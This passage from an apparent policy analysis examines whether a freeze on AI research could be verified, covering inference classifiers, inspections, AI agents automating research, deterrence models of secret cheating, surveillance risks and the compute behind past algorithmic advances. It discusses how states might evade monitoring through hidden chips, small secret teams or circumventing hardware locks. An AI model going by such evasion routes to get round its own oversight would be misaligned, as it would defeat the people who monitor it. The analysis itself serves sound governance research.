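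Inspectors would check how declared chips are being used. They could review training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would keep a secret group from using the largest clusters to scale up its discoveries. They could also monitor inference, the everyday use of trained models. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, would scan users' requests and the model's answers and flag any that amounted to forbidden research. AI companies already run classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but it would be far harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifier covers every relevant chip.

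The remaining measures would limit what a secret project has to work with. An agreement might cap computer code at 5 percent of a new model's training data and require new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Governments could also require companies to guard existing models and unpublished methods more closely. Scher doubts that company security would hold against a well-equipped state. Methods are especially hard to guard because a valuable one can be small enough for an employee to remember.

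### Forbidden and permitted work look alike

Inspectors who find a hidden fab would recognize it as a breach, but they may not be able to tell whether a group of researchers training a small model is breaking a research freeze. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train could also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train, and the code for the two might differ by a few lines. Researchers often cannot tell in advance where a result will be useful, which makes the 2025 draft's exemption for medical work hard to apply. Scher says registering research plans has the same problem, because the later effects of research are hard to predict.

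Meters on the chips help only a little. Software can sometimes classify a computing job from its power draw and memory use. This could be enough if an agreement banned all new training, since inspectors would only have to tell training from inference. But most realistic bans would allow some training, and two training runs can have the same power draw while testing different ideas.

An outsider who can measure only a lab's total computing power can miss a large change in what its researchers are doing. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons, and over the next week the computing power for models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that allocations to other models rose enough to make up about 85 percent of the decline, so the total across the training work OpenAI analysed barely changed.

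### When AI systems do the research

Most methods for finding secret projects depend on the people working on them, who can talk, change jobs or have a crisis of conscience. AI systems are taking over a growing share of these people's work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had contributed fewer workdays than humans. OpenAI says it now has the equivalent of a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

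Other figures from late 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" that share of the company's AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speed-up to AI, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

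AI research still needs people to set priorities and decide which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents succeeded at, a person stepped in at least once. An hour of an agent's time is also worth less than an hour of a researcher's, so the figure of 3.1 workdays overstates the agents' contribution.

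Even partial automation reduces the number of people who could report a violation. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a team of n people is exposed within a year is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 87 percent for 200 people and about 10 percent for ten. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, since a government would choose people it trusts, but a smaller team is still less likely to leak. People outside a team may also learn less about its work if its members take their technical problems to AI agents instead of colleagues. Several OpenAI groups hold office hours to help researchers with such problems, but agents now solve many of them, so attendance has fallen and one group has stopped holding the sessions.

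AI systems that do research need chips to run on. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage each consume more than $7,000 of agent time a day at customer prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that money would rent nearly 120 of them around the clock. The real number is probably lower, because customer prices include a profit. Ten such researchers might therefore need up to about 1,200 chips, close to the size at which Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a cluster. Cheaper models would need fewer chips, and Scher notes that small ones can run on consumer hardware.

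As long as AI research needs both experts and chips, inspectors can look for either. Once models can do the research alone, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and verifying the research freeze becomes about as easy as verifying where the world's chips are. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The one advantage for inspectors is legal, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than closely monitoring a person.

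Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research freeze and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The reasons for optimism seem likely to weaken first. One is the small number of researchers, which makes a freeze easier to verify only while people do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

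### Why a fab is easier to inspect than a laboratory

Political scientists who compared 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to drones, found that two factors help to explain which ones states managed to limit: whether an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how much else an inspection would expose.

An arms control agreement is harder to verify if military use of a technology looks like civilian use, or if inspections would expose other secrets. States can cope with either problem alone. A nuclear plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose from a distance. But nuclear technology has few uses and sits apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Shipyards hold many secrets, but a battleship looks so unlike a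 cargo ship that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. When both problems were present, as with drones, cyber weapons and satellites from the 1970s on, negotiations nearly always failed. The main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major problems with verification.

The comparison covered weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not computer chips or manufacturing techniques. The two questions still apply to a freeze if "forbidden" and "permitted" replace "military" and "civilian".

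| Activity | Can inspectors tell forbidden from permitted? | What else would an inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new leading-edge fab | Yes, usually before it opens | Little, because most of the evidence is outside |
| Raising output at an existing fab | Yes, with meters and counts of machines | Some trade secrets and customers' orders |
| Improving a process inside a fab | Often not until the chips appear | Some of the chipmaker's most valuable knowledge |
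| AI research at a declared laboratory | Only by reading code and research plans | Training methods, future products, and possibly users' data or military work |

Inspectors can check the main limits on chip factories, as they can with warships, without a thorough inspection. A thorough one could reveal a lot, because the factories serve phone makers, carmakers and armies. Inspectors can also recognise AI chips fairly easily by their large high-bandwidth memory and the circuits for multiplying matrices, as Scher and colleagues point out. AI research is harder to verify because banned work is difficult to recognise and checking for it could expose secrets. Some political scientists expected both problems for AI in general, and predicted that attempts to control its military uses would fail because governments would refuse to disclose their algorithms.

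Developers' reluctance to share details of their AI research can be strong even when no foreign government is involved. Anthropic invited METR in and let it share its main conclusions about risk freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. Chinese inspectors at an American laboratory, or American inspectors at a Chinese one, would want the same kind of detail.

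Automated code review could ease this problem because inspectors would receive only the findings. But the laboratory would have to trust that the software does not leak its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the laboratory has not tampered with it. Governments may also accept more exposure than they did over drones or satellites if they come to believe that a violation could kill everyone. The historical pattern describes how technology affects the odds when other things are equal, which they would not be if governments were that afraid.

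### Monitoring researchers and civil liberties

To verify a research freeze, governments would collect a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Scher's list of methods includes regular interviews, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces without personal phones, and sting operations that invite people to join a fake secret project. Classifiers on declared chips would scan the requests of everyone who uses an AI model on those chips. A government that controlled the classifiers could also use them to look for political dissent.

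Scher calls such misuse a major risk, citing political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by enforcing a vague rule against work the agreement permits. The danger depends heavily on the method. A confidential channel for whistleblowers gives a government little power over anyone, while constant monitoring of researchers' computers gives it a lot.

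Some safeguards work against the purpose of the monitoring. The 2025 draft suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent mistreatment by foreign officials. If that country is running a secret project, its own officials would be present when the researcher is asked about it.

Bans on research also raise constitutional questions. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, and much of what they know is already public.

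Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their proposed agreement but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology with hardly any public oversight. They propose to limit abuse through international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. Their argument will persuade only readers who think such a superintelligence is likely soon. The draft agreement also gives individual researchers little protection, because it leaves penalties to each country's own agency. A researcher falsely accused by a repressive government would have to seek justice in that government's courts.

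## What a secret violator gains and risks under each freeze

A government considering secretly breaking an agreement would weigh its chance of being caught, what it would gain if it succeeded, and what it would lose if it were discovered. A freeze can therefore hold even if inspectors would miss many violations, as long as violators would gain little, but a large enough gain can make it fail despite good inspectors.

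*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this decision for weapons, to explain why states keep paying for arms races when a negotiated limit would leave both sides better off. In the model, two rival states bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One could arm in secret, while the other watches and can respond with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own. Under a deal, the watching state offers more generous terms in return for a promise not to arm. If it discovers cheating, it withdraws those terms and both states go back to arming or fighting.

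### When a deal holds without inspections

Sometimes the watching state can rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement of this kind a closed deal. They prove that one is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a payoff one period from now is worth today, as a fraction of its full value |
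| λ | Chance that one period of cheating succeeds |
| τ | Detection probability: the chance that the watching state notices a period of cheating that has not succeeded |
| S | Surplus: what the deal saves both states together by sparing them an arms race or a war |
| k | Cost of cheating for one period |
| W | Value of the violator's position after success |
| V | Value of the violator's position after discovery and punishment |

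The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from success, multiplied by the chance of success and discounted because it comes a period later, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the violator's expected loss. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for obedience without ending up worse off than with no deal. The violator loses this reward if the cheating succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if it fails and the watching state notices. The bracket is the total chance of these two outcomes.

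In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman derive the condition by comparing payoffs in the next period. An obedient state keeps the deal. A cheating state gets W if it succeeds and V if it fails and the other state notices. If it fails unnoticed, it keeps the deal and can try again. They also show that their main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

### A secret fab and secret research compared

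Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Let a period be a year and δ be 0.95. A payoff of 1 a year forever is then worth 20 in total, and a surplus of S = 10 means the deal saves half of everything at stake. Let W−V be 12 for both kinds of cheating.

| | Secret fab | Secret research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in a year (λ) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Detection probability (τ) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
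| Cost (k) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss from cheating (left side) | 7.79 | 3.18 |
| Temptation (right side) | 0.14 | 3.37 |
| Does the deal hold? | Yes | No |

The freeze on fabs deters cheating by a wide margin. Satellites and delivery records would probably reveal a secret fab, and its expected gain of 1.14 barely exceeds its cost of 1, leaving a temptation of only 0.14. Even if the fab were three times as likely to succeed, the temptation would be 2.42, well below the expected loss of 8.17.

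The research freeze narrowly fails to deter cheating. Secret research costs a twentieth as much as a secret chip factory, succeeds more often and rarely attracts attention. Raising the probability of detection from 0.05 to about 0.08 would be enough to deter it, which seems within reach of a good intelligence service.

That narrow margin depends on questionable assumptions. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods in which cheating has only a small chance of success, and a 30 percent chance in a single year fits that assumption poorly. They also assume that the watching state never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating. They think a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to obey. False alarms would be far more common for research than for fabs, since forbidden and permitted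 experiments look similar. The assumption that success becomes public at once does the most to make the research freeze look better than it is.

### When success stays secret

A state that has acquired a powerful new weapon wants its rival to know, because it can then demand better terms. A government that has found a much cheaper way to train AI has less reason to announce it. An announcement would expose the breach and might help the rival find the same method, while using the method secretly lets the government keep the benefits of the agreement for as long as nobody notices.

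A small change to the condition, which Coe and Vaynman do not make themselves, fits this case. If success does not reveal the violator, the bracket shrinks to τ alone:

δτS ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

The violator now loses S only if the rival notices, whether or not the research has succeeded. With the same illustrative numbers, the research freeze needs a detection probability of about 0.35, up from 0.08. The freeze on fabs would need less than 0.02.

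If each member of a secret team again has a 1 percent chance a year of exposing it, a team of about 44 people would have a 0.35 probability of being detected. The threat of discovery would deter only teams larger than this.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, arrives at a similar figure using different assumed payoffs. In Gan's example of a pause between two AI powers, obeying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows discovery is worth 1.0. Cheating stops being the better choice when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. The similarity between 32 and 35 percent means little because both sets of payoffs are invented, but both calculations suggest that deterrence can work without near-certain detection. Gan also points out that deterrence is weaker than prevention.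 At a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that miscalculated and cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

### A hidden method needs chips

A better training method is useful only when run on chips, so the same discovery helps a violator with many chips far more than one with few. The table shows the effective compute of a secret project, measured in H100 equivalents running the old methods.

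| | Old methods | Methods ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hidden chips | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 hidden chips | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The discovery makes each chip ten times as useful, so it adds the equivalent of 9,000 chips to the small project, which has 1,000, and 900,000 to the large one, which has 100,000. For the same reason, someone who has the method gains ten times as much from each hidden chip. A violator who breaks one freeze therefore has more to gain by breaking the other.

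If inspectors track chips so well that a violator has few to spare, and W−V falls from 12 to 4 as a result, the research freeze needs a detection probability of only about 0.11, down from 0.35. The threat of detection would then deter any secret team of more than about 12 people. Enforcing the hardware half of the agreement therefore lowers the detection probability that the research half requires, even if inspectors learn nothing new about laboratories. If scarce chips also reduced the chance of success from 30 percent a year to 10 percent, the required probability would fall below 0.04.

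This partly answers a pessimistic rule from Baker and colleagues, who reason that a rational violator cheats where detection is least likely, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance in the agreement's weakest part. On that view, monitoring chips carefully would achieve little if laboratories went unwatched. The rule leaves aside practical differences between ways of cheating, which matter a lot here. A government can violate the research freeze with little risk, but it may then have a method it cannot use on a large scale unless it takes the greater risk of getting chips as well. If it needed both secret research and a secret fab, and the illustrative detection chances of 0.05 and 0.8 were independent, it would escape notice only 19 percent of the time.

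A secret violator could avoid building a fab by using chips that disappeared before the freeze. According to Epoch AI, indictments and press reports alone describe diverted or missing chips equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China had obtained legally or made itself by the end of 2025. The fall in W−V from 12 to 4 is plausible only if such stocks are small.

A government could also perfect a method in secret, then expel the inspectors and run it in the declared data centres on its own territory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly warn that under an agreement that only verifies how chips are used, members keep large amounts of computing power that they could turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Tracking these chips would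 do little to reduce the value of a hidden method. An agreement could reduce it only by keeping the declared stock small or by requiring chips to contain devices that physically prevent forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, however, that if a state found a way around these devices, it could pull ahead quickly while its rivals' chips stayed locked.

Openly breaking a freeze would at least warn the other side. The value of that warning depends on how long they have to respond, and in Gan's model that time shrinks as computing power grows during a pause.

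### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors could raise τ if governments let them in, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. They conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, even if one side could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough inspections, the slow side would see the cheating begin and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of competing.

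An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The watching state needs enough access to be confident that its rival is complying. But with too much access, it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the watched state can tolerate only a limited amount. If verification requires more access than that, no open deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman think this explains many failed negotiations, from the 1920s to the Cold War and Iraq.

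They illustrate the trade-off with two nuclear bans. The choice between them resembles the choice between freezing fabs and freezing research. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, inspectors need to visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. To check a ban on turning the material into weapons, they would need to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing conventional explosives. The weapon-making ban therefore needs more intrusive inspections for the same chance of detection, and the inspectors would see more secrets.

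An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, describes large-scale AI computing as an awkward middle case for verification, because a training cluster of thousands of chips is at least a physical object. An experiment on sixteen chips is closer to the article's hard case, a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

An inspector who reads an AI laboratory's code to look for a banned method learns the method, a problem mostly absent from Coe and Vaynman's military examples. The inspector's own government then needs only the chips to run it. In the online debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040, one participant proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, with strict secrecy towards everyone else. Another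 replied that if anyone discovered an extremely efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could secretly run it without the other finding out. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the technology enough not to use it, even while suspecting that its rival might.

Tight control of chips could make a research freeze easier to agree on by lowering the detection probability it requires. Suppose a government would accept laboratory inspections that raised the detection probability to 0.2, but nothing more intrusive. It would reject a freeze that required 0.35. If scarce chips reduced the requirement to 0.11, the government could accept the freeze, and inspectors could leave the most sensitive code unread.

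Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that tells each side only whether the other is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out the other side's spies. For AI research, the third party would also have to keep any discovered method secret from the governments that employ it.

### A small stock in a world with few chips

Scarcity can also make cheating more attractive. If everyone else has very few chips, a government that has hidden some may have a large share of the world's computing power. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100 equivalents would equal 0.5 percent of a declared stock of 20 million, but 20 percent if an agreement reduced the declared stock to 500,000.

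Coe and Vaynman draw the same implication from their model for nuclear weapons. A limit of a hundred warheads, they observe, needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the rival has none. In the condition adapted for research, if scarcity raised W−V from 12 to 16, the required detection probability would rise from 0.35 to about 0.47.

The effect was central to an exchange about *AI 2040*. The scenario's main proposal, Plan A, lets the number of AI chips grow under inspection while governments try to slow progress in AI methods. One critic preferred to destroy many of the existing chips, the leading-edge fabs and the lithography machines. If the agreement then collapsed, the critic expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. A defender of the scenario thought this might be as good as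 Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. The defender argued that a secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but if the chip industry were gone, it might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 while talks about restarting AI dragged on. By then it might be only a few years from automating AI research.

Such a project would have the equivalent of 1 to 10 million of today's chips by the formula for effective compute, a formidable lead if others had kept to the freeze. The defender did not claim to know which plan would be safer.

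The critic replied that chips probably wear out after about five years of use, so the project would lose its hardware unless it could find replacements. The critic also estimated that espionage would expose the project with a probability of more than 70 percent, and that countries that had already destroyed their own lithography machines would very likely bomb it. Even a government with the world's smartest AI would need factories and robots to turn it into military power, and others would notice the construction in a world with little such industry. Under Plan A, by contrast, a violator could apply a secret discovery to enormous data centres and robot factories that already existed.

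The 70 percent figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, it is far above the 47 percent needed in the illustration. It applies to a project with 100,000 chips, but one with 1,000 would be much harder to find. The argument from the chips' five-year lifetime is weaker, because a government could leave spare chips switched off until it needed them.

Whether chip scarcity helps or hurts a secret violator depends largely on its goal. If it needs a fixed amount of effective compute to build a superintelligence, its rivals' lack of chips does not bring it closer, and a shortage that also limits its own stock holds it back. If it only wants to be ahead of its rivals, for instance in cyberattacks, a small hidden stock is worth more when they have none. A treaty that sharply reduced declared chips without first accounting for missing ones would give the greatest advantage to whoever had hidden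 the most.

### States, companies and individuals

Coe and Vaynman's condition applies to states, because only a state can lose the surplus from an agreement between states. Companies and individuals would face different rewards and penalties.

A major government could gain the most from cheating, since it could combine secret research with hidden chips and choose staff it trusted. The critic of *AI 2040* could not think of anyone besides the United States and China who might run a secret project with 100,000 chips. A government also has the most to lose, since discovery could end the agreement, start a race or provoke an attack. It could keep its own police away, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from other countries.

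A company would normally break a research freeze to make money, which requires selling something. A suddenly better or cheaper model would attract attention from customers, competitors and inspectors, so successful cheating by a company tends to become public, as in Coe and Vaynman's original condition. A company that relies on declared data centres could also lose access to them. Companies are more likely to cheat in small steps, presenting a forbidden improvement as ordinary engineering.

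The critic of *AI 2040* invented an example of how this might happen under rules that allow some research. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. A lenient regulator has approved the work, but outside academics suspect that the model has also become smarter and that the paper omits important details. The American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time its talks with India make any progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The example shows how a violation might be too small to justify a diplomatic crisis but still lead to a series of others. The critic doubted that such rules could slow progress by more than a factor of two and expected those most willing to bend them to gain the most.

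Companies and individuals have already broken hardware rules on a large scale by smuggling American chips to China. Smugglers don't need a strategic motive, because they profit from selling the chips. A government could end up with a large undeclared stock of chips on its territory without having organised the trade, and could later take over that stock.

Individual researchers gain least from breaking a research freeze but can do some of the most lasting damage to it. They risk prison and have little prospect of power or profit. Their motive might be curiosity, conviction or a wish for recognition. Recognition requires publishing, which exposes the researcher but also gives the method to everyone, including governments with hidden chips. Punishing the researcher afterwards would not make anyone forget the method. A smuggled shipment, by contrast, contains a limited number of chips that wear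 out and that the police might still recover.

### Research as insurance

A government might do forbidden research to gain an advantage, or because it cannot check whether its rival is doing the same. Even if it would prefer that both sides obey, it might keep a small secret programme so that it does not fall far behind if the rival is cheating.

Aarne and Petrie's simple model of an agreement between two powers helps to separate these motives. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a disaster, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

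U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

They suggest that U(W), the value a government places on victory, is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 0.1. At those limits, a government would need more than a 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If cheating were discovered quickly, the government's chance of winning might be close to 50 percent, too low to justify the attempt. The threshold is sensitive to U(W), and would fall to 56 percent for a government that valued victory at 2.

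Fear of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive in this model. By the same inequality, once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5, no head start is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. They admit that the model overstates the effect of fear, because a violator with a huge lead could slow down and take fewer risks while staying ahead. A participant in the *AI 2040* debate also objected to relying on fear, arguing that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit for AI but each would still gain an advantage by going slightly above it.

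The inequality applies to a government that believes its rival is obeying. Aarne and Petrie do not calculate what happens if it has doubts, but their payoffs allow a rough estimate. Suppose the side that cheats first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Cheating against an obedient rival then has an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945, slightly less than the 1 from cooperating, so a government confident in its rival's obedience also obeys. If the rival is already cheating, obeying has an expected payoff of only 0.405. Starting a secret programme would raise the government's chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent and its expected payoff to 0.675. On these numbers, cheating is the better choice if the government thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is more than 17 percent.

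If faster detection reduced the first cheater's chance of winning to 60 percent, the government would need to be about 58 percent sure that its rival was cheating before it was worth cheating as insurance. Inspectors can therefore discourage this kind of cheating by limiting how far ahead a cheater could get, even if they cannot remove all suspicion.

Governments have much less need to insure themselves against a rival's cheating under a fab freeze than under a research freeze. A government that sees its rival break ground on a forbidden fab has years to protest, impose sanctions or start building its own, so it loses little by obeying until then. With research, the first clear evidence may be a finished model, and by then it may be too late to respond. The need for insurance would grow as research required fewer people, because each side would know that the other could easily hide a small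 team.

A government could do insurance research without producing a powerful AI, by leaving new methods untested at large scale and using them only if the agreement collapsed. The value of the methods would then depend on how many chips the government could use at that moment, including those in its own declared data centres. A small declared stock of chips makes this insurance less useful, for the same reason that it makes a hidden method less useful to someone seeking an advantage.

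If inspectors discovered such a programme, they would find it hard to tell from an attempt to win. The researchers, experiments and secrecy would look the same, and a government planning to cheat for advantage would also say it was only being careful. Aarne and Petrie note that discovering one secret data centre would raise the question of how many others exist. The government responsible might rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Otherwise its rival could easily become suspicious enough to think a secret programme of its own prudent, and two governments that both preferred the freeze could end up breaking it.

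## Whether scarce chips hold back research by themselves

If finding better training methods required large experiments, governments that controlled the chips would also control much of the research, without having to read anyone's code. If small experiments were enough, a hardware freeze would barely affect research. Good evidence supports both views, largely because inventing a method takes far less compute than showing that it works in large models.

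### How much compute past inventions needed

Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that later proved useful, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described them in unusual detail, and collected 36 innovations from these models and their predecessors. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and they include network designs, ways of preparing text and techniques for spreading a training run over many chips.

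For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and added up the FLOP used to train every model in it, including those trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need a lot of hardware but very little computation. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took negligible FLOP to develop but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run.

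The transformer took little compute to develop. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A single H100 running at half its theoretical speed could repeat all their experiments in about a day.

Barnett then counted the innovations that researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. About half needed fewer than eight H100s, which is the source of Scher's figure. A cap on total FLOP equal to that used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

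The amounts were rising fast, however. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, the 2025 draft's ceiling for a legal training run. A cap of eight chips might then rule out far more than half of new methods. But researchers may have used more chips simply because they had them.

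That uncertainty affects all of Barnett's figures, since researchers with plenty of computing power have little reason to use less of it. Other gaps make the totals understate the computing power that research used. The totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, earlier work that an invention built on, and most of the later work that tested it in larger models. They also exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything done after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason.

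Barnett also counted every innovation equally, so a minor speed-up counts as much as the transformer. Weighting them by importance would not necessarily make a cap look more effective, because the most important innovation on the list was also among those that took the least compute to develop.

### How much of the gain came from scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the benefits of new methods rather than the resources needed to develop them. They started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

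They first trained small transformers, replacing modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 290.

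Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A simple formula explains the widening gap. If a transformer's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) as training compute C grows, and an LSTM's in proportion to C^(−b), with a larger than b, the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(a/b − 1). If a/b were 1.25, for example, a thousand times more compute would make the advantage 5.6 times larger.

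Most of the newer components saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested, so they did not change the slope. The other change that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 had put too much compute into model size, which wasted little compute in small models but more in large ones.

Extending these curves to the scale of typical leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the following division:

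| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Methods that help about equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The savings multiply together, to about 3,360 before rounding, so each share is a share of the logarithm of the total. Measured this way, two compute-dependent innovations account for 88 percent of the gain. Somebody who kept training models with only 10^16 FLOP might have seen about a 20-fold improvement over the whole period.

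Much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress may have come from using known methods with more and more compute. A freeze on compute would stop that part of the progress even without a ban on research.

The percentages depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, several orders of magnitude less than the models the results were applied to. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain.

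Better training data could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI suspects it explains a large part of recent progress, and cites DistilBERT, a small model that was trained to imitate a larger one and kept 97 percent of its abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. Somebody had to train the larger model first, but under a freeze many such models would already exist. If data matters this much, scarce chips would hold back research less than the table suggests.

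### Methods that look bad in small tests

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known methods by comparing each with its predecessor at low and high compute. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at both, and compute-dependent if it helps less at low compute, where it may even do harm. From published results, they estimated compute savings for two methods they classed as compute-dependent: 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The compute-independent methods they studied each reduced compute less than twofold.

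They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Sparse attention, which lets a model consider only some of the earlier text at each step, needed nearly twice the compute of the standard method in the smaller model but only about 4 percent more in the larger one. A researcher with enough chips for only the smaller model might have rejected sparse attention.

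Combining three compute-independent methods improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller model, which suggests that research could continue with few chips. But the same combination gave only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger model, so the methods may not be fully independent of compute. The methods classed as compute-dependent only came close to breaking even, and the experiments did not reach the scale at which they should have produced a gain. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits could slow progress but not stop it.

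### Can thinking replace experiments?

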